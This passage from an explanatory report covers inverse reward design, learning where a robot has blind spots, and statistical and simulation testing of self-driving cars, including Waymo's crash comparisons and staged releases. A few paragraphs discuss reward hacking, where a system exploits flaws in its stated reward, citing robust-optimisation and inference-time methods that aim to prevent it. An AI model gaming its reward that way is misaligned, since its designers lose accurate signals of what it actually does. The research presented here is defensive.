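- β measures the designer's reliability. A designer with a β of zero writes weights at random.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

This is the likelihood, the chance that a designer who wants w* writes w̃. Bayes' rule turns it round to give the posterior, the probability that a candidate list w is what the designer wants:

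P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the objective, and φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) over the paths that w̃ produces in M̃. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every objective the designer could have written.

### Why the robot goes round the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The designer wants the robot to prefer dirt to grass and tests it on maps that contain only those two, but the maps it faces after release also contain lava.

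The numbers in this example are invented. On the training map, the robot can cross four squares of grass or go round on six squares of dirt. Dirt has a weight of −1. The true weight of grass is either −3 or −1, and the true weight of lava is either +8 or −10. All four combinations are equally likely at first, and β is 1. The designer can write an objective that sends the robot across the grass or one that sends it round on the dirt, and writes the second.

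| True weight of grass | True weight of lava | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +8 | −12 | −6 | 0.998 | 45% |
| −3 | −10 | −12 | −6 | 0.998 | 45% |
| −1 | +8 | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 5% |
| −1 | −10 | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 5% |

The likelihood in the first row is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²). The written objective has raised the probability that grass has a weight of −3 from 50% to 89%. Neither route contained any lava, so lava's weight was multiplied by zero in every calculation and is still equally likely to be +8 or −10.

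On a new map, the robot can take a straight route across three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour across eight squares of dirt. Suppose the written objective gives lava the same default weight as dirt, −1.

| Route | Written objective | If lava is +8 | If lava is −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | +5 | −13 | −4 | −13 |
| Round | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

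A robot that follows its written objective goes straight over the lava. A robot that plans for the average of the objectives its designer might have meant does the same, because averaging discards the uncertainty about which one is right. A risk-averse planner goes around the lava because it compares routes by their worst cases under those objectives.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a method for inferring objectives from demonstrations, has a similar example with one unknown square. Going through that square was worth 8.0 on average and avoiding it 5.2, so a planner that used averages went through. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of going through fell to 2.7 and the planner went round the square.

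Designers don't have to think of lava for the cautious robot to avoid it, but they do have to assume that something they haven't thought of could be very harmful. If the possible weights for lava were +1 and −3, the worst case for the straight route would be −6, and the cautious robot would also cross the lava.

### When lava has no feature of its own

In the simplest experiments, the robot's software had a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, and the robot reliably avoided lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but conflicting readings for a new kind of square, which one sensor registered as grass and the other as the target. The robot went to a square that both sensors registered as the target.

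Those tests make the task too easy, because a designer who builds a lava indicator has already thought of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore removed the indicators. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer used 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target to fit a formula that turned these numbers into rewards. Many formulas would produce the same behaviour on familiar terrain but give lava very different rewards. Some of them penalise lava heavily, so the worst-case planner mostly avoided it, even though nobody had told the planner about lava.

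The method did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier labelled some lava squares "target", much as a classifier with three classes can label a horse and rider "cyclist". A planner that receives only labels, as in the classic driving pipeline, can't recover the classifier's uncertainty.

### Asking the designer

Acting cautiously is less useful than finding out what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who is programming an assistant to buy flights. She adjusts its objective until it picks a $7 nonstop flight from a test list. She also dislikes overnight flights, but forgets to penalise them because the assistant never wrongly picked one during testing.

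Alice's finished objective shows only which flight is best. To learn more, the software gives her a choice between two objectives, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best on the list, but her choice of the second objective shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. The software looks for questions that Alice can answer with confidence but whose answers it can't predict.

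In simulations where a program stood in for the designer, asking as few as five small questions gave better results in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava, because the designer has to see a situation that contains it.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that chooses new situations to show the designer of a robot's objective. In a simplified driving simulation, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane past traffic cones and other cars. Fourteen robotics experts acted as designers, setting the weights of features such as speed and distance from other vehicles. After each revision, the software proposed the scene in which the designer's next choice of weights should reveal most about the intended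 objective.

Choosing scenes this way produced objectives that led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than choosing scenes at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes were often uninformative because earlier revisions had already dealt with them. One useful scene was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current objective led to a crash. In others, the car narrowly missed something without breaking any of the test's rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them.

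Designers may also find it easier to write a separate objective for each situation and let software combine them than to write one objective for all situations. When Ratner and colleagues tried this with a grid and a simulated robot arm, participants took 51% less time on average, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new situations was 70% smaller. However, the researchers showed participants the desired path, which real designers have to work out for themselves.

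More recent work directs the questions at particular gaps. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* examines the teacher's demonstrations to find features that the teacher handled inconsistently. It discards the weights it had inferred for those features, then asks the teacher to compare pairs of movements that differ in them. In simulation, this gave results 13% better than standard questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also helped.

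But that explanation can backfire. If people consider only the distance from a person, their answers don't show how to balance that distance against the distance from a laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations improved at first and then declined.

### Learning blind spots from corrections

A machine can also learn where it tends to be wrong without learning the right objective. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, its software represents a scene with an ambulance the same way as one without, so the car keeps driving with high confidence. The paper defines a blind spot as a representation for which the software's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that share that representation.

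One correction is therefore enough to mark a blind spot, but many uncorrected drives can't rule one out. A hundred safe drives past delivery vans don't show that a car can safely ignore an ambulance its software can't distinguish from a van. The method combines the corrections for each situation and trains a model to predict blind spots in situations the machine hasn't encountered. The machine then requests help when the model predicts one.

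Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games. In one, a bird flies between pipes, and flying high near copper pipes is dangerous, but the software can't tell copper from steel. A program stood in for the human expert and objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the software decides when to ask | Share of the time it asks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | −316 |
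| Learned from corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting every difference from the expert as a mistake | 23% | −186 |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting only differences the expert rejects | 5% | −373 |
| Always asks | 100% | 13 |

Corrections closed more than half the gap between never asking and always asking, while the software asked only 14% of the questions. The demonstrations, though more carefully checked, did worse than never asking. The expert flew low from the start, so the demonstrations contained little about the dangerous positions the software would get into by itself. Recordings of good human driving have the same weakness. Test operators supply corrections when they take over from a car, but they have to notice the danger in time.

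### Things the machine cannot represent

All these methods need some trace of the new thing in the machine's data. The blind-spot model can learn about ambulances only if they correlate with something the software detects, such as size or colour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records each square only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighting of the three colours would express "avoid lava", so the correct objective wouldn't be among the candidates.

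Language models may help by supplying concepts that the designer left out. *GIFT* (2026) uses one to infer the intention behind a person's demonstrations, such as storing valuables. A robot arm then correctly chose to store a phone that wasn't in the demonstrations. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a robot proposes objects or effects that its model of the world may lack, then acts to check whether they exist. This is a reasonable way to find out what is in a cupboard, but a robot shouldn't drive onto lava to find out whether it is harmful.

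Inverse reward design also addresses only gaps in the objective. He and Dragan explicitly assume that the car's model of the world is good enough. The method would therefore have done little to protect Elaine Herzberg, since Uber's software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The San Antonio flood is more like Lavaland, because the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on. A worst-case planner would have stopped if its candidate objectives included a large penalty for deep water.

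### Caution without paralysis

The same planner might also stop for every puddle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would go around a giant pot of gold. A car meets slightly unfamiliar things all the time, and stopping for them can also be dangerous.

The action a planner uses as its zero point affects how easily it becomes paralysed. Suppose driving on scores 10 and waiting scores 2 under one candidate objective, but 0 and 1 under another. If waiting is the zero point, driving on scores +8 or −1, and the car waits because the worst case is below zero. If driving on is the zero point, waiting scores −8 or +1, so the car drives on for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they used the average features of the training paths as zero, which favours familiar behaviour over standing still.

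Another way to limit caution is to consider fewer objectives. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider only rewards that have a given correlation with the stated one in the situations an existing policy visits. They train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. That reward can assign arbitrarily low values to situations the existing policy never visits, so training strongly discourages the new policy from visiting them.

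To make this less extreme, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features. The resulting policy did best when the worst-case reward was built from the same features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training. This limit makes a machine less cautious because it relies again on the designer's list of features being complete.

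Asking for help avoids some of this trade-off. An agent using the method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts normally in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor in the rest. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets the aim of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while the rate of questions falls towards zero. The paper multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because success at other steps can't make up for a disaster. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

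This approach suits a delivery robot that can wait on the pavement much better than a car travelling at 45 mph, unless the car recognises the unfamiliar situation early enough to slow down. The approach also needs a measure of closeness that puts a horse far from a bicycle. Out-of-distribution detectors face the same problem.

### The cost of the calculation

Exact inference is impractical because computing Z(w) requires the software to plan a path for every objective the designer could have written. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are 10 billion objectives.

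Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One replaces the full set of objectives with a random sample. The other treats the written objective as if it were demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, so that existing methods for learning from demonstrations can be used. Mindermann and colleagues planned the paths for a small pool of objectives once and reused those paths. Even the type of question that needed the most computation took only a few seconds to choose.

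Proposing new scenes takes more computation. With 1,000 candidate objectives and 1,000 candidate scenes, He and Dragan's method would have to plan a million paths in each round. But engineers can do this work before release, when a delay of hours doesn't matter. The car could then store a hundred sampled lists of weights and score each possible path against all of them, which takes far less computation than repeating the inference on the road.

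### How close this is to real vehicles

Recent experiments have extended to physical robots and language models. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses a real robot arm that carries a knife through a kitchen and has to keep the blade from pointing at a cat. Liu and colleagues included a language model test in which a small model supplied the stated reward and a much larger one supplied the true reward. Their method achieved a better worst-case score than the earlier method it builds on. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also assumes that every stated reward is imperfect. Its method limits how hard a system searches for the highest-scoring answer, since a very high score may come from a flaw in the scoring.

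There is less evidence for vehicles. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies the idea to a ground robot that avoids terrain whose reward weight is uncertain. He and Dragan's merging task is closer to ordinary driving, but the other cars move at constant speed, and the two researchers wrote that real-world systems would need more work. Their method also needs a simulator that contains the situations the car will meet.

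Even so, choosing scenes for designers looks more practical for cars than planning for the worst case on the road, because it doesn't require split-second inference and a poor suggestion wastes an engineer's time rather than stopping traffic.

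## How much testing would show that a self-driving car is safe?

Even after engineers have searched for gaps, somebody has to decide when a car is safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. The obvious test is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated that such a test would take from about 12 years to thousands of years when measuring deaths.

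### Where the 275 million miles come from

Let F be the chance of a failure, such as a death, in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A dangerous car can therefore pass the test by luck, but a longer test requires more luck. To have confidence C that a car's failure rate is below F, the test must be so long that a car with a rate of exactly F would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

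(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F).

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

The required distance in miles is about 3 ÷ F, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

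These are minimum distances, because they assume that the car never fails. By the same method, a test with one death would have to cover about 435 million miles, and a test with two deaths about 580 million. A safe car can also fail the test, since a car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

### Why a small improvement is so hard to show

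Over 275 million miles, human drivers would average three deaths, and a car that is 20% safer would average 2.4. Chance can easily change such small counts by one or two, so the test couldn't show that the car is safer. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the distance, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the distance, so a long enough test would reveal the difference. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would total about 124 deaths and the car about 99, give or take 10.

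That is roughly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated it would take to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. If the car had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe through test driving before release. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, but fleets are now much larger. Waymo's driverless total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) to 271.3 million at the end of June, an increase of about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years, but Waymo would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

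### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was injured than estimated for human drivers, counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
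| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties, and exclude freeways. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

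Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 8 in its centre. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 6.5, even if human drivers average 3.5 across the city because they mostly drive in the suburbs.

The comparison must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad if we divided the human drivers' crashes by their total miles.

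In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Only 22% met that standard. In about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers.

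This method depends on the researchers' judgement, but it is unlikely to share all the errors in Waymo's method. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate of 3.77, because they didn't adjust for unreported crashes or for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The latest rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is 55% below even the lower estimate. The missing adjustments make that comparison unfair to Waymo, so the true reduction is probably larger.

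The cars' advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over the same distance, while its cars had 15. For crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, the figures are 169 and 88. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the reporting companies, a method that doesn't require mileage data. Its findings agree with Waymo's results at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, but the method can't show whether the cars crash less often overall.

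### Empty cars, slow roads and drunk drivers

Robotaxis are empty much of the time, so they have fewer occupants to injure. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Koopman estimates that a robotaxi should harm only a third as many occupants as an ordinary taxi. If each has one passenger half the time, the robotaxi carries an average of 0.5 people and the taxi, including its driver, carries 1.5.

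Empty cars explain only a small part of the difference. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, the 81% reduction would have been roughly 74%. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who are no safer when the car is empty.

Another criticism is that Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow city streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures too, but the comparison still includes other fast roads. About half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. None of the five areas in Waymo's figures gets much snow. The results are therefore strong evidence about city driving in mild weather, but little evidence about driving on snowy rural roads.

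The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes sense for estimating how replacing today's drivers would affect injuries, but a car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can compare its cars with newer human-driven ones, and vehicle age made little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

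In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark. Their opponents have the opposite incentive. Miller (2026) disputes a report by Impact NYC, which found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's national figures imply only about three such crashes in 271 million miles, so any comparison that relies on those figures is very uncertain.

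Most other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so they can't make even a disputed comparison in public. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging safety claims. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every company to report its mileage by month and city, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, would solve much of this problem cheaply.

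### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer crashes in this combined category, about 3 instead of 58. It doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. A car can count as involved even if someone else ran into it. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one of the two crashes, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after being hit by another car, which drove away.

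Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that these figures give Waymo a worse death rate than the average American driver. Waymo had one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. But this compares a count of vehicles in fatal crashes with a count of deaths. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure includes one death, although two vehicles were in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles on comparable roads were in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles, so Waymo was doing slightly better when both were counted the same way.

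Neither result means much. Waymo's cars had been in only two fatal crashes, so their true rate of fatal crashes could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

The longer record, 271 million miles, is more encouraging. Human-driven vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's cars were in no more than three, if its count of three crashes with serious injuries or deaths is complete. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so luck could reasonably explain the difference. Koopman told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to find out. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* attacks Zipper's article for doubting that the safety benefit is very large. The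 Argument has the better case about injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, but Zipper is right that nobody knows yet whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths.

### Does each update reset the odometer?

All these totals combine miles driven under many versions of Waymo's software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight. The table shows how long a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then take to rebuild the evidence, based on Waymo's human benchmarks and the IIHS rate for fatal crashes.

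| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | About 8 months |

(The last distance is shorter than 275 million miles because this benchmark counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.)

A large fleet can restart its mile count after each software release and still drive enough miles to judge the risk of injury crashes. If a release made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would have about 15 injury crashes in a week instead of the usual three, and should notice quickly. But a company that released major updates every few months would never drive enough miles on one version to judge the risk of deaths.

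Discarding all the old miles after each update would waste useful evidence, though. Most updates leave most of a car's behaviour alone, and Waymo's advantage has lasted through many versions. A 2017 study of its test cars, which then belonged to Google, found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, close to the 68% in the IIHS study. But counting all the old miles in full means assuming that no update ever does serious harm. Suppose one update in 100 makes fatal crashes 20 times as likely and the rest leave the rate unchanged. The expected death rate after an update is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19 times the old rate. The average increase is modest, but it comes entirely from the rare bad update that a company needs to catch.

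Companies use regression testing, in which engineers run a new version through scenes that earlier versions handled, to find anything that has got worse. Waymo's Trent Victor told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing, including simulation and real driving. If the new software handles 100,000 recorded scenes at least as well as the old, there is good reason to count the old version's miles as evidence that the new one is safe in similar scenes.

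The reply is weaker for situations missing from the test library. For example, Waymo's tests before its August 2025 release didn't reveal that some cars would drive past stopped school buses. Miles driven by older versions should therefore count as evidence that a new version is safe only to the extent that the regression tests cover the situations those cars encountered. The company should also watch the first weeks after each release for new kinds of mistakes as well as more crashes.

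### A good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars drives 100 million miles in a year and has 67 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 377. The fleet also has a fault that causes crashes not counted in the 67. When an ambulance is parked with its back doors open, the cars pass too close, and they hit a paramedic one time in 100. Human drivers hit a paramedic one time in 10,000 in the same situation. The fleet meets 1,000 such ambulances in the year.

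| | Fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes elsewhere | 67 | 377 |
| Paramedics hit | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | 77 | 377.1 |
| Reduction in the total | 80% | |

The fleet is a hundred times as dangerous to paramedics as human drivers are, yet its overall safety advantage has fallen only from 82% to 80%. A company that tracked only total injuries would probably attribute the change to chance. If the cars frightened paramedics without injuring them, the total wouldn't change at all. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses likewise added nothing to its injury figures.

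Koopman expects society to demand that robotaxis be judged incident by incident for years, even though he doesn't think this is the best way to reduce total harm. Looking at incidents separately is also practical, because ten injuries with a common cause may need only one repair, while the other 67 may have dozens of causes. The good average is a reason to keep the fleet running while engineers fix the fault, provided they can keep the cars away from open ambulances until then.

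### Testing a rare scene without waiting for it

Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road miles with simulation and scenario testing. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage a particular situation many times, in a simulator or on a closed course. They can then estimate the overall crash rate by adding up the scenarios:

crashes per mile = sum of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter).

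The robotaxi company Zoox decided its cars were ready in a similar way, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). It added up the calculated risks and compared the total with American crash data, adjusted for the roads its cars use. Its goal was to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. It then started with a small fleet and checked its prediction against actual driving, which now totals 3 million miles.

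Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once in every 1,000 miles a car drives, and that this is dangerous only when the pedestrian appears less than a second ahead of the car, which happens in 1 encounter in 10,000. If engineers simulate 10,000 of these encounters at random, about one will be dangerous, which is too few to learn from.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases common and then corrects for having done so. The engineers run 1,000 simulations and make half of them the dangerous kind, which is 5,000 times its natural share. Each crash in that half therefore counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. If the car crashes in 100 of those 500 runs and in none of the others, the estimated chance of a crash per encounter is

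100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. Engineers using ordinary encounters would need about 5 million simulations to see 100 crashes. On the road, with one encounter every 1,000 miles, they would need 5 billion miles.

This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but it depends on the engineers knowing which cases are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 in 50,000 of the encounters they considered safe, perhaps because it misjudges people carrying open umbrellas. There is a 99% chance that none of the 500 ordinary runs will end in such a crash, and the estimate is then half the true figure. If one does, it counts as about two crashes, and the estimate is about 50 times the true figure.

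Test results also depend on where the scenarios come from. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But fatal human crashes include only situations that people handled badly. They leave out situations that nearly every human driver handles easily and the software doesn't, such as meeting the pickup truck in Phoenix that a tow truck was pulling backwards.

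### Rebuilding roadworks from dashcam videos

Ordinary drivers' dashcams record many more places and odd situations than any company's test fleet. But a simulator needs a map and the position of every object in metres, and these positions are hard to get from a single camera because it doesn't measure distance.

*Dash2Sim* gets the scale by matching each video to Google Street View pictures that were taken at known locations on the same road. Software then tracks the vehicles, cones and barriers and places them in a 3D model of the scene. This produced 4,244 simulated scenes of roadworks in 17 American cities.

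To check the scenes without inspecting them all by hand, the researchers replayed the original driver's path in the simulator. None of the drivers had caused an accident, so a penalty for hitting something or leaving the road probably meant that the reconstruction or the map was wrong. They tested planning software on the 2,201 scenes where the replay scored above 90 out of 100. They had trained all of this software on ordinary driving. In the results below, the other traffic followed its recorded path and didn't react to the car.

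| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto, without its safety rules | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto | Learned, with safety rules | 57.5 | 4.7% |

PlanTF had few collisions partly because it made little progress. The planners with written rules did best, although learned planners might be expected to cope better with situations that no programmer listed. All the planners did poorly, though, because they often failed to change lanes where the roadworks required it. Pluto followed the permanent road quite well but had more trouble with the temporary one. Its score rose from 57.5 to 68.8 when the researchers stopped penalising the planners for using lanes outside the human driver's route.

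These scenes would be harder for a real car, because the simulator gave the planners the exact position of every object, while a real car has to detect the cones and can't look up whether a lane is closed. The way the scenes were selected may make the test easier still. The replay check can reject a good reconstruction when the roadworks forced the driver to do something the simulator penalises, and those scenes may be the most useful. *Dash2Sim* acknowledges that a low score doesn't prove a scene is wrong, and describes plans to release the rejected scenes as well.

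### What a simulator leaves out

Rebuilding a scene requires a recording of it. Generative simulators, such as the M4World model that made extra clips of tree-hauling trucks, can produce many variations from a few recordings. Engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as a truck's speed or the lighting, to find when the software starts to fail.

However, a simulator tests only the situations that a person or model has put in it. Engineers can use a model to generate random scenes, which may include some they would never have imagined, but the model draws on its own training data and may leave out the same situations they would. For example, a model trained only on American streets is unlikely to generate a scene with a kangaroo.

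A simulated scene can also look right but behave differently from the real world. If a simulator shows a flooded road but doesn't model the force of the water, a car that slows down and drives into the flood, as one did in San Antonio, will pass the test.

Once their cars are on the road, companies can measure part of this gap by checking how many real incidents match a scenario they had simulated. If 30 of the next 100 incidents match nothing in the library, the simulated crash rate leaves out a large part of the risk, and companies can use the Good-Turing method to estimate how much more remains unseen. Zoox's comparison of its predictions with real driving is a weaker check. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes in 3 million miles. That is enough to reveal a badly wrong prediction about common crashes, but a deadly scenario that Zoox left out of its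 sum might not have occurred yet.

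## How are driverless cars released in stages, and what do the stages catch?

Companies release driverless cars in stages because neither test driving nor simulation can prove a car safe before release. Each stage exposes the car to more of the real world or removes a safeguard, and the company should move to the next stage only when the results so far justify it.

### From the simulator to paying passengers

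Development usually starts in simulation and on closed courses, then moves to public roads with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Next, the company's staff ride with nobody in the driver's seat. Members of the public ride after that, often by invitation before the service opens to everyone.

| Stage | Main protection | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No real people are involved | Anything the simulator leaves out |
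| Closed course | Engineers control the scene | Anything nobody thought to stage |
| Public roads with an operator | The operator can take over | What the car would have done without the operator |
| Driverless trips for staff | Few cars on chosen routes | Rare events and the habits of ordinary passengers |
| Driverless trips for the public | Limits on area, speed and weather | Events too rare for a small fleet to meet |

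When an operator brakes for a pedestrian, the drive doesn't show whether the car would have braked on its own a moment later. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator to find out, but the simulated pedestrian may not react as the real one would. The operator also has to pay attention, and the one in Tempe did not. Waymo's safety report (2020) includes fatigue management for its trained drivers.

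Waymo's employees were the first to ride driverless cars on Los Angeles freeways (Los Angeles Times, January 2025). They also tried the service at Miami's airport, according to Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025). Employees know they are taking part in a test, so they are likely to report anything odd. But they may also behave better than the public, so a staff trial might never produce a case like the one Baron describes in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In that case, a cyclist filed a lawsuit saying a passenger opened a Waymo car's door into her path, although the car has a system meant to prevent this.

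During the public stage, the company widens the area, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. Waymo expanded south from San Francisco in steps from August 2024, reaching Mountain View in June 2025 and San Jose that November. Changing one thing at a time makes a new problem easier to trace to its cause, but in November 2025 Waymo opened freeways to the public and extended its Bay Area service on the same day.

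Waymo (2021) describes a review of each new software release before it reaches the whole fleet. Staff from many parts of the company compare the results of every test method with targets set in advance, then make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which makes the final decision. Setting the targets in advance matters because a company that has already announced a launch date can usually find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

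### Tesla's shorter route

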